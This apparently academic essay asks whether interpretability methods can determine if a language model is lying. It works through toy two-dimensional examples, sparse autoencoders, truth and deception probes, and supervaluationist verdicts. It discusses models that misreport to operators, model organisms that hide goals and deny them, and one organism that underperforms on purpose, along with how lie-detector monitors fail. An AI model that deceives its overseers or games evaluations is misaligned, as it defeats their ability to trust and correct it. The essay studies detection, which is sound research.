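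Establishing premise 4 therefore requires two decompositions of the same network that meet the same standards of accuracy, simplicity and fit under intervention, but differ on whether the network represents p as true. The engineer's activation vector looks like such a case, but whether it is one depends on how its two divisions score on those standards.

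## A worked example with numbers

Two dictionaries of thousands of units are too large to compare by hand, so the two cases below use two dimensions, where the comparison takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The cases are illustrations, not measurements of a trained network. The meaning of each direction, the activation and the model's next action are all stipulated. In both cases, an operator asks about the drain valve, and the model answers "closed" but holds back a scheduled refill. The refill would be pointless if the valve were open.

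### Case one: a unit for two facts at once

The activation vector is (1, 1). Dictionary A has two units, (1, 0) for "valve open" and (0, 1) for "alarm silenced". Dictionary B has the same two units and a third, for "valve open with alarm silenced". The third unit points along the diagonal, and dividing by √2 gives it length 1 like the others, so its direction is about (0.71, 0.71). The sparsest codes are

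$$\text{A: } (1, 1) = 1 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0, 1), \qquad \text{B: } (1, 1) \approx 1.41 \times (0.71,\ 0.71).$$

The strengths add up to 2 under A and 1.41 under B. By the usual convention, strengths cannot be negative and a unit is active when its strength is above zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) also follows this convention. The "valve open" unit is therefore active under A and inactive under B, so a unit-level criterion based on this unit flags the answer "closed" as dishonest under A but not under B.

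Either dictionary could reasonably be accepted. Each rebuilds the vector exactly. A is simpler in that it has fewer units, while B needs less activity to describe the same recordings. Suppose that among the recordings where the valve is open or the alarm is silenced, both are true in half. A then needs an average total activity of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and B needs 0.5 × 1.41 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.21. Interventions don't favor either dictionary, because the later layers receive the vector and not the code. To change (1, 1) to (0, 1), the engineer turns one unit off under A. Under B she turns the combined unit off and "alarm silenced" on, and the later layers receive the same vector as under A.

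Training can easily produce a dictionary like B. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six units, one per colour and one per shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine units, one per combination, and represent the same square with one. Training penalizes activity, so it favours the combined units.

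*Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, a LessWrong post, describes the same result in small networks with a two-dimensional activation space. The networks' inputs always contained one feature from each of two pairs, and sparse autoencoders trained on the activations mostly learned diagonal units, each standing for a combination of features. A commenter explained this with the same arithmetic as above, in which separate units need a total activation of 2 and a diagonal unit needs √2. Commenters disagreed about whether the autoencoders had made a mistake. One argued that they had succeeded, since nothing in their training data showed which axes the experimenters had chosen. The plant's recordings are more informative if the valve is sometimes open while the alarm is on, because the vector (1, 0) then occurs by itself.

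### Does the combined unit restore agreement?

The content of B's third unit entails that the valve is open. A criterion based on whether any active unit's content entails "valve open", rather than on whether one particular unit is active, would therefore flag the answer under both dictionaries. This inference about belief is fairly safe, because someone who believes that the valve is open and the alarm silenced normally believes that the valve is open.

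But it does depend on the label. Suppose maintenance is the only time the valve is open while the alarm is silenced, and the researcher who examined the third unit labeled it "maintenance". The label would predict perfectly when the unit is active, but no one could infer anything about the valve from it without knowing the plant's routine.

Something similar occurs in trained models. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, with a unit that seemed to detect words beginning with S. That unit was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word, and a unit for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" unit's direction overlapped only about a fifth as much with a probe for initial S, but the unit was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe. Removing its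 contribution made the model much worse at naming the first letter. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out of the unit, removing the rest had no significant effect. The "short" unit therefore carried the information about S, although its label doesn't mention it.

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and they found it in every language-model dictionary they tested. In their toy model, one feature occurred only when another was present, and the unit for the more general feature learned to be active only when the specific one was absent. B's first unit works the same way. It is labelled "valve open", but it is active only when the valve is open and the alarm is not silenced. Its inactivity at (1, 1) is therefore not evidence that the network fails to represent the valve as open.

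In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues set out a construction that moves gradually from one kind of dictionary to the other. Applied to the plant, it requires that the alarm is silenced only when the valve is open. For any number δ between 0 and 1, the state is

$$(1, 1) = (1 - \delta) \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (\delta,\ 1).$$

As δ rises from 0 to 1, the strength of the first unit, "valve open", falls from 1 to 0, and the second unit carries more of the information about the valve. The reconstruction remains exact and the total activity falls from 2 to 1, so the sparsity penalty is lowest when the "valve open" unit is inactive. (If every direction is rescaled to length 1, the total still falls, from 2 to 1.41.) A monitor that raised an alarm when the "valve open" unit's strength exceeded 0.5 would stop raising it at δ = 0.5, although the network and its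 activations had not changed.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that hierarchies of concepts naturally cause absorption, which may be why it persists despite careful training. One remedy is a nested dictionary, whose first few units must also reconstruct the activations without the rest. In a toy model in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an ordinary dictionary's general unit was inactive whenever a specific one was active, and a nested dictionary avoided this. But as Shi and colleagues point out, nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance and doesn't show that the model uses it.

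The dot product of (1, 1) with the "valve open" direction is 1 under either dictionary, so the readout avoids the problem of labels. Under B, the combined unit supplies all of it, since 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1. Any later component that reads this direction receives the same signal. The two dictionaries describe one vector and give the direction (1, 0) the same meaning, so the disagreement in case one is only apparent and is not the disagreement about content that premise 4 requires.

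Comparisons between networks can mislead in a similar way. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks with identical features can look less alike than two networks that share only some of their features. The standard measures compare activations, which reflect how each network encodes its features as well as which features it has.

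### Case two: three directions in a plane

Now the network has to fit three features into two dimensions. It gives them directions of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

| Content | Direction |
|---|---|
| valve open | (1, 0) |
| pump running | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| tank full | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Small networks do learn this arrangement. According to Shi and colleagues, triangles were among the shapes in Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

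The valve is open and the pump is running, both at strength 1, so the state is the sum of the first two directions, (0.5, 0.87). The engineer knows the three directions and wants to recover the strengths from the state. The directions sum to zero, so she can add the same amount to all three strengths without changing the state. For example, strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce the same state as 2, 2 and 1. The sparsest code without negative strengths is 1, 1 and 0, which correctly gives "valve open" a strength of 1.

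If the engineer allowed negative strengths, strengths of 0, 0 and −1 would be sparser still, and the valve unit would be inactive. But the features in this toy network are never negative, so this state occurs only when the valve is open and the pump is running. A researcher who labelled the negative strength correctly would label it as meaning exactly that, and the disagreement would be only apparent, as in case one.

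A readout along the "valve open" direction gives a different number:

$$(0.5,\ 0.87) \cdot (1,\ 0) = 0.5.$$

The valve contributes 1 and the running pump contributes −0.5, because its direction points partly the opposite way. Shi and colleagues call these the signal and the cross-talk. With the valve open and nothing else active, the readout would be 1.

The unit's strength also depends on how the code is computed. A one-pass encoder takes the vector's dot product with each direction and replaces negative results with zero. It is exact when only one feature is active, but here it returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which rebuilds only half the vector. An engineer who requires accurate reconstruction can reject that code and keep the one that gives the valve a strength of 1.

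Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain why such gaps may matter in large networks. A network can represent a concept as a direction even when a linear probe can't recover it. They estimate that with a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active ones and a linear method about 20,000. A typical layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one. The nonlinear method still needs a good dictionary of directions. In their simulations, sparse coding worked nearly perfectly with the true directions, but sparse autoencoders often learned directions that were badly wrong. The engineer in case two already knows the right directions, so her job is much easier than a real researcher's.

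She could choose another linear readout, with weights (1, 0.58), which gives the state a score of 1 because the second weight cancels the effect of the pump. This readout is correct as long as the tank isn't full. But when the valve is open and the tank is full, it scores 0, so an engineer who trained it only on recordings with a part-empty tank would then get a wrong answer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a similar test with three features in two dimensions. They withheld one pair of features during training, and linear probes that fitted the training data well could fail when that pair appeared.

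### One signal, two thresholds

Suppose two later components in the network read the projection onto the "valve open" direction. One holds back the refill when the projection exceeds 0.4. The other makes the model report "open" when the projection exceeds 0.6 and "closed" otherwise. The projection is 0.5, so the model holds back the refill and reports to the operator that the valve is closed.

Here are the verdicts in both cases:

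| Criterion | Case one: (1, 1) | Case two: (0.5, 0.87) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-level: the "valve open" unit is active | Dishonest under A, not flagged under B | Dishonest (strength 1) |
| Unit-level: some active unit's content entails "valve open" | Dishonest under both | Dishonest (strength 1) |
| Readout-level: the projection onto "valve open" exceeds a threshold | Dishonest under both (projection 1) | Dishonest with a threshold of 0.4, not flagged with 0.6 (projection 0.5) |
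| Behavioural: the model acts as if the valve were open | Dishonest | Dishonest |

The behavioural row includes the refill as evidence. A behavioural test that only compared the model's answers with one another would miss the conflict in case two, because the model would say "closed" every time the operator asked about this state. In case one, the first row differs from the others, but the disagreement disappears when we compare what the units represent and not just their labels. A rule that counts only verdicts on which acceptable decompositions agree could then keep the verdict of dishonesty.

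The readout-level verdict in case two is harder to settle because there is no obvious threshold. If the network represents the valve as open when the projection is high enough to affect what the network does, then 0.5 is high enough for the refill but too low for the report. An engineer could instead use the sparse code to recover the valve's full strength of 1, but neither later component computes that code, so the network works with 0.5.

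On one description, the model believes that the valve is open, acts on that belief, and tells the operator the opposite, so its answer is dishonest. On another, the model is divided between a part that controls the refill and treats the valve as open, and a part that controls the report and treats it as closed. The answer accurately expresses the second part, so it is unclear whether the model as a whole believes what it said. Calling this a half-belief doesn't help much, because the model doesn't hesitate over either the refill or the answer.

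Further experiments could help show which description fits better. If the engineer stops the pump, the state becomes (1, 0), the projection rises to 1, and the model reports that the valve is open. This suggests that the pump was interfering with an otherwise accurate report. If the second direction represented "an inspector is asking" instead of "pump running", the arithmetic would be the same, but the model would report an open valve correctly except when an inspector was asking, as a liar might.

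If the third direction is active instead of the second, meaning the tank is full and the second feature is absent, the state is (0.5, −0.87). The projection is again 0.5, and the model again reports "closed". A model that misreported the valve to deceive inspectors would have no reason to do so just because the tank was full. Errors that occur regardless of what the other active feature means are evidence of interference and against an intention to deceive. In case one, the projection of 1 is above both thresholds, so a report component like this one would have output "open". Something else must have overridden that clear signal to produce "closed", which makes the answer a better candidate for a lie.

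These experiments provide evidence about intention, which the traditional definition of lying requires. They don't settle whether the model in case two was honest in the sense of asserting only what it believes, because both descriptions predict the same results. More measurements wouldn't decide between the descriptions, because the engineer already knows every number in the toy network. The choice of dictionary isn't the source of the difficulty either, since the engineer has the right three directions and a unique sparsest code. Even if every network had a single correct decomposition, one part could still treat p as true while another treated it as false.

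## Do decompositions disagree about what a model believes?

The toy network in case two has one correct set of directions only because the example stipulates it. Nobody knows the directions in a trained network in advance, and researchers who divide the same network in different ways often get different parts. Premise 3 requires several of these divisions to be about equally good. Premise 4 requires equally good divisions to differ on whether the model represents a particular proposition as true. Most of the published evidence is about premise 3.

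### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared eight sparse dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 units, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They moved units from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the change in the smaller one's error when rebuilding the activations. If the error fell, the unit carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and now counted it twice.

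Of the 1,536 units in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, error rose by 0.589 in the smallest dictionary and by 0.293 in the larger one.

Suppose one of the engineer's dictionaries has a unit for the open valve and another doesn't. She can see that the second does worse on the recordings where the missing unit would be active, so she has a reason to trust the first. The two dictionaries are not equally good for this question, so premise 3 does not apply to them.

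Leask and colleagues also tested whether units can be split into smaller parts. They trained a second dictionary, with 2,304 units, to rebuild each direction in a 49,152-unit dictionary from about four parts. The unit for "Einstein" broke down into parts for scientists, famous people and German things, among others. A language model shown only the descriptions of the parts picked the right unit out of five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

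This is mostly a difference in level of detail, like the combined unit in case one, not a contradiction. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They are unsure whether a canonical list exists.

### Many algorithms for one small network

Stronger evidence for premise 3 comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They listed every part of the network that could compute XOR perfectly by itself, and found 85 such circuits. They also listed every consistent way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8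 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The neuron means "at least one input is on" if a researcher draws the line between "off" and "on" at 0.25, and "both inputs are on" if she draws it at 0.75. Either label can be part of a consistent account of the network if the labels of later neurons fit with it.

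Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could correspond to each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm. The tests therefore did not distinguish between the two algorithms, although researchers often rely on such tests to choose between rival accounts.

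The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once lowered the number, but it stopped falling significantly after four functions. This makes it hard to extrapolate to language models, which are far larger but also do far more. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why, though they do not claim that their result carries over.

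It is unclear whether this is a disagreement about belief. The interpretations do assign different contents to the same neuron, which dictionaries of different sizes usually do not. However, the neuron in the example has three levels of activity, so a researcher not restricted to on-off gates could describe it as counting the active inputs. Both labels would then follow from one better description. Even where no such description exists, the accounts agree on what the network computes and differ only on the steps. At the plant, if they disagree only about how the network gets from the sensor readings to "the valve is open", the verdict on honesty is the same under every account. It changes only if they disagree about whether the network ever reaches "the valve is open".

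### Four ways for two analyses to differ

Suppose two engineers analyse the valve model and reach opposite verdicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) helps to sort out why. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper argues that interpretability methods produce similar artefacts, and it separates four kinds of failure:

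| Failure | Example at the plant |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | The engineers used recordings from different shifts, and more data would bring them together |
| Misspecification | Both fitted a linear probe, but no linear probe works well for this model |
| Non-identifiability | Both accounts fit all the relevant evidence equally well and still conflict |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | One engineer measured whether the valve's position can be decoded, and the other whether the model uses it |

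Of the four problems, only non-identifiability supports premise 3. The paper regards it as the deepest of them and argues that the most common interpretability tasks suffer from it. Sometimes it arises because the method admits too many explanations, and researchers can restrict them, for example by preferring simple ones. Sometimes it arises because the network has several pathways that would each produce the behaviour alone, and researchers can run more targeted interventions. These remedies may not narrow the explanations to one. When several remain tied, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily.

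Many apparent ties between decompositions may also come from lax tests. In one demonstration, a probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 film reviews with an accuracy that looked meaningful. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Some methods for matching algorithms to networks return explanations even for random networks. If a method does nearly as well on a network that has learned nothing, its score on a trained network is weak evidence that the decomposition is acceptable.

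Shi and colleagues add a distinction that matters more for honesty. They grade claims about a feature on six levels, which for the valve would be as follows:

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some readout of the activations predicts the valve's position better than a guess made without them |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of readout recovers the position to a stated accuracy |
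| 3. Identification | The researcher has found the feature directions themselves |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions that the researcher did not use to build it |

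A level can be met even when the one below it is not. In case one, for example, the feature's value was decodable although the dictionary remained unidentified, because the readout gave the valve's position under either dictionary.

Judging whether a model is honest requires the value of one feature and evidence that the model uses it, not a complete and unique dictionary of features. The evidence from Leask and colleagues about the dictionary can therefore be correct without undermining a readout-level criterion for honesty.

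Readouts can still disagree with one another. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a network stores two on-off features, say an open valve and a running pump, in a single number, the first minus the second. A rule that reads a positive number as "valve open" and a negative one as "pump running" fails only when both are on, which is rare if each is rare. But the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance in either feature, however rare they are. An engineer who used only linear probes might wrongly conclude that the model hardly represents the valve.

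### Truth probes

Early direct tests of truth readouts gave poor results. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30B, training them on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on statements of scientific fact, which were not in the training data, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions of such statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

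Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on more data, including the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%. At one layer it rose from 37.3% to 60.1%, so the old and new probes, which read the same activations, must have disagreed about the truth of at least 22.8% of the statements. But neither probe was very accurate, and the same test showed that the old one was worse.

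They also rebuilt a method by Burns and colleagues that uses no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation values that add up to about 1, with one high and the other low. The probes met this requirement almost perfectly, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. Most had only learned which sentences contained a negation. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones.

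More training would not have solved this, because the probabilities of any proposition and its negation add up to 1, and that includes "this statement is true and commonly believed". Coherence therefore can't separate truth from the many other properties that satisfy it equally well. Labels help, but only where people know the answers, and a probe for "true and easy to verify" would match a truth probe on every statement that researchers can confidently label. The two probes could differ about the valve at night, when nobody can check it.

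### One model, two thousand probes

Later work mostly shifted from detecting truth to detecting deception. A common metric for these detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect performance is 1.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell whether a model had been prompted to play an honest person or a deceptive one, with the same factual sentence following both prompts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe scored above 0.96 on tests for behavior such as concealing insider trading and deliberately failing a safety evaluation.

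Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They varied the pair of prompts, the factual sentences, the layer, and the tokens each probe took its input from. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, the layer for 2.7%, and the factual sentences for 2.5%. In a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%.

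The choice of prompts used to build a probe can greatly change its verdicts. MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, includes a set of lies about known facts. On these, the original prompts gave a probe with an AUROC of 0.374, so it usually ranked the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie. Prompts about lying under pressure gave a probe with an AUROC of 0.697. Since AUROC is the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, the two probes must order at least 32% of the pairs of lies and honest replies differently. On another dataset, where the model is explicitly told to lie, the original probe scored 0.984 and the best alternative scored 0.985.

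A pluralist about decompositions might welcome this result because it suggests that different probes suit different purposes. Natarajan and colleagues similarly recommend that organizations decide which type of deception worries them and use a matching probe. But the operator at the plant doesn't know which type she faces, if any, so she may be unable to pick out the right probe even if it exists. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the lies can be distinguished from the honest replies using activations at that layer, although such probes may rely on features peculiar to a dataset.

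These studies judge which probe is right using labels based on how models behave. One type of lie in the Liars' Bench dataset (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a wrong answer that a model gives when instructed to deceive, about a statement it otherwise answers correctly (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). Spontaneous lies are harder to collect and seem harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared a lie detector with a second one, retrained on activations from the model being trained. The two missed lies at the same rate, within error. Both separated lies from honest replies well when a prompt had asked for the lie, with scores from 0.90 to 1.00. For unprompted lies in the 70-billion-parameter model, the retrained detector scored 0.72 and the original 0.53. The detectors therefore differed most on the kind of case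 that the valve model presents, where the original was barely better than chance.

### Whose belief does the probe follow?

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing premise 4 directly. It compares eight existing linear probes using 8,916 responses from three models. Half the responses come from the ordinary assistant and half from the same models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Asked whether a film crew staged the 1969 Moon landing, the assistant says no and a model playing a conspiracy theorist says yes.

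A probe could mark the conspiracy theorist's answer as false, following the assistant's view, or as true, following the character's. Von Klinski and colleagues count only the first label as correct. They define the model's default belief as what the assistant consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie, and they check this by sampling five answers to each question. Many of the probes failed, especially when the researchers placed the true and the false answer after the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicated which answer was true.

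They then built three tests to find out what the probes had learned instead of truth. In each, the true answer lacks some property that true answers usually have:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give the false answer than the true one.
- In the persona test, the model plays someone who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
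- In the compliance test, the model must answer in square brackets, and the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new probe, trained on simple facts with answers that conflict with the instructions, passed all three and did best on the characters.

So differently trained readouts of one model give different results for the same responses. This doesn't establish premise 4, which requires at least two acceptable readouts. A reasonable standard of acceptability would include the three tests, and only the new probe meets that standard.

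The probes also disagree about the conspiracy theorist partly because they measure different things. One may accurately track what the character believes while the other accurately tracks what the assistant believes. Once the engineer specifies whose belief she means, the results no longer conflict, just as two speeds for the same passenger do not conflict once someone names the frame of reference. She has to choose, and her choice affects the verdict. Von Klinski and colleagues choose the assistant because a user who reads a falsehood faces many of the same risks whether or not the model was playing a part. They acknowledge that falsehoods told in character are not clear examples of deception.

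Long conversations raise a similar problem. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked directions that correlate with factuality. Information that a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The change was generally consistent across many layers. A probe the engineer fitted on short exchanges might therefore return "valve open" at the start of a shift and "valve closed" eight hours later, with no change in the sensor readings.

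There are two ways to describe the shift. The model may now believe something else, or the direction may no longer mean what it meant at the start, in which case the probe needs refitting. This is closer to a disagreement about content than a difference in dictionary size is, because the same vector counts as a belief that the valve is closed under one description but not the other. The study's finding that information unrelated to the conversation generally kept its status gives a way to tell them apart. If "Paris is in France" still scores as true at the end of the shift, the direction has not simply reversed its meaning, and the better explanation is that the model's representation of the valve has changed. The engineer could then check whether the model still holds back the refill.

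### Falsehoods that the text cannot reveal

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set out working criteria for belief and then tested whether probes track it. On their definition, a model believes a statement in a given context if any of three conditions holds. For the statement "the valve is open", the conditions would be:

- **Contextual evidence.** The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a gauge reading that shows the valve open.
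- **Neutral elicitation.** The model says that the valve is open once the researcher removes whatever pressure would be expected to make it say otherwise, and changes as little else as possible.
- **Training-instilled belief.** The model did well on training data that it could do well on only by taking the statement to be true.

None of these conditions mentions a unit or a direction, so the definition doesn't depend on a decomposition. But under the first condition, a model counts as believing something whenever it has been given the evidence, even if it overlooked that evidence. And because any one condition is enough, a model could count as believing both that the valve is open, because of the gauge reading, and that it is closed, because it says so when no one is pressuring it. The criteria are convenient for labelling data, but we can't use them to tell which belief the model acts on.

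Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, labelled by whether the model contradicts something that the context establishes. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that no reader could detect from the text, using eight model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. Each pursued a hidden goal and denied it when asked. The probes had to distinguish these denials from the same model's honest denials of goals it did not have.

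*Telling FIBS* reports probe AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight model organisms, a success in a setting where *Did you lie?* (2026) had found probes ineffective. The probe scored 0.81 and 0.83 on two others and 0.63 on the last, which had learned to underperform on mathematics. *Telling FIBS* argues that the probe was right in that last case and the label wrong, because the model may not have believed, in that context, that it had the goal. It supports this with other tools for interpreting activations and with a test in which the score rose to 0.93 after an example of the hidden behaviour appeared in the context. *Did you lie?* had already raised the possibility that model organisms don't hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The explanation is plausible, but anyone who reinterprets a label whenever a probe disagrees with it will never find the probe mistaken, so the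 explanation should be judged mainly on the independent evidence.

One organism promotes a fictional company to enterprise customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%. It flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The network thus seems to believe that it has a hidden goal when it talks to enterprise customers, and to lack that belief when it talks to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona might "believe" that it has no hidden goal. As with the conspiracy theorist, the belief is relative, but to a persona rather than to a way of dividing the network.

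*Telling FIBS* also contains evidence of agreement. Four probe designs, from a linear probe on single layers to a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, were trained on the same data. In a test of whether agents were secretly pursuing a side task, their scores were within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, two of the designs both scored 0.98. Each therefore orders about 2% of pairs of examples wrongly, so the two can disagree on at most about 4%. A much simpler measure, the model's own probability of admitting the falsehood when asked, did about as well as the transformer probe on the hidden goals, with a median score of 0.913 against 0.908.

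However, the probes had the same training data, and Natarajan and colleagues' results suggest that training data matters more than design. High scores also limit disagreement only on cases like the labelled ones. Two detectors that are each right on 98% of clear cases may still disagree about the valve.

### A direct test

No published study appears to have compared the results of several differently trained dictionaries and probes for one model, transcript by transcript, while holding them all to the same standard. The materials for such a study are available. Von Klinski and colleagues have released their responses and code, Liars' Bench has about 5,000 labelled transcripts for each of several models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their training data and probes.

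The experimenter would start with one model and one set of transcripts, which should include instructed lies, lies under pressure, character play, and uninstructed cases like the valve, where nobody knows the answer. She would train many readouts of the same layer with different training data, designs and random starting points, and many dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities.

She would decide what makes a readout or dictionary acceptable before looking at any disputed transcript. A readout should pass the likelihood, persona and compliance tests, perform much better on the trained model than on a randomized copy, and identify a state that changes the model's behaviour when she alters it. A dictionary should reconstruct the activations to a stated accuracy and preserve the model's behaviour when the reconstruction replaces them.

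If a researcher tests for a belief by training a linear probe on all of a dictionary's units, the choice of dictionary hardly matters. A dictionary rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of its directions, so any linear readout of the rebuilt vector is also a linear readout of the units. Accurate dictionaries would therefore agree almost automatically. To test unit-level criteria, she should limit the probe to a few units, or check whether the content of any active unit entails a claim such as "the valve is open".

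Raw agreement would be misleading, because two readouts that never flag anything agree perfectly. A better measure is how often readouts differ on transcripts that at least one of them flags. The experimenter would compare this rate with the rate for copies of one readout that differ only in their random starting points. If copies differed on 6% of such transcripts and readouts with different training data differed on 7%, the training data would add almost no disagreement beyond noise. If the second figure were 30%, the verdict would depend substantially on the experimenter's choice of training data.

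Even a figure of 30% would not establish premise 4, since the readouts might differ because she lacks evidence. She would next raise the standard, add training data, and run new interventions on the disputed transcripts, such as changing the gauge reading and checking whether the refill goes ahead. If the disagreement shrinks at each step, the earlier verdicts were uncertain rather than indeterminate. Premise 4 would gain real support if the readouts kept disagreeing on the same transcripts however high she set the standard, as long as several readouts could still meet it.

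## Counting only what acceptable decompositions agree on

Even if the acceptable readouts of the valve model still disagreed about some of its answers after that test, they would probably agree about many others. One way to repair internal-state criteria is to accept only the verdicts that hold under every acceptable decomposition and leave the other cases undecided. The argument would still be right about the disputed cases, but it would not apply to the rest.

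### The rule and where it comes from

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the class of acceptable decompositions, and let $B_d(p)$ mean that the model believes p under decomposition d. The members of the class may be dictionaries, each with a rule for getting from active units to beliefs, or readouts of the whole activation vector. Then:

- The model determinately believes p if $B_d(p)$ holds for every d in $\mathcal{D}$.
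- It is determinately dishonest if it determinately believes p and asserts not-p.
- It is determinately honest in asserting not-p if it determinately believes not-p.
- Otherwise the verdict is indeterminate.

The class of acceptable decompositions must have at least one member. A statement about every member of an empty class is automatically true, so if no decomposition met the standards, the model would count as determinately believing everything, including contradictions.

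The rule has the same form as supervaluationism, a method that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised in the 1960s for sentences containing names that refer to nothing. "Pegasus likes licorice" seems to be neither true nor false, because there is no Pegasus. The method counts a compound sentence as true if it is true under every way of assigning truth values to such sentences. "Pegasus likes licorice or Pegasus doesn't like licorice" is therefore true, although neither half is.

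Kit Fine applied the method to vague words in the 1970s. "Tall" has no exact cut-off, but a speaker could set one at 180 cm or at 185 cm without misusing the word. A man of 210 cm is tall on every reasonable cut-off, so he is tall. A man of 182 cm is tall on some and not on others, so it is indeterminate whether he is tall. The repair uses acceptable decompositions in place of reasonable cut-offs.

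Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold instead that "tall" has a sharp cut-off that nobody can discover. An engineer could likewise believe that one decomposition of the valve model is right although she can't tell which. She could still follow the rule, but an indeterminate verdict would then reflect only her ignorance.

### Believing one of two things

Supervaluationism has the odd consequence that a patch of colour on the border between red and orange is determinately red or orange, but neither determinately red nor determinately orange. This is because every way of drawing the border puts the patch on one side or the other, but not always the same side.

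The same can happen with beliefs. Suppose the plant has a drain valve and a bypass valve. Half of the acceptable decompositions attribute to the model the belief that the drain valve is open, and the other half attribute the belief that the bypass valve is open. It is then determinate that the model has one belief or the other, but neither belief is determinate. A person who knows that one of the valves is open, but not which, is in a different state. She has the single belief that the drain valve or the bypass valve is open, whereas each decomposition attributes a specific belief to the model, and nothing settles which one it has.

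Suppose the model tells the operator, "The drain valve is closed. The bypass valve is closed." Under every decomposition, one of these sentences contradicts what the model believes. So the model determinately said something it disbelieved, though neither sentence is determinately the dishonest one. The rule above misses this because it requires one belief that all the decompositions share. The supervaluationist method decides under each decomposition whether the whole reply is dishonest and then compares the verdicts. This is better, since the operator mainly wants to know whether she can rely on the reply.

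### If any invertible map is acceptable

The results depend on which decompositions count as acceptable. A verdict is determinate only if all of them agree on it, so accepting another decomposition can remove determinate verdicts but never create them. If very many are accepted, there may be no determinate verdicts left.

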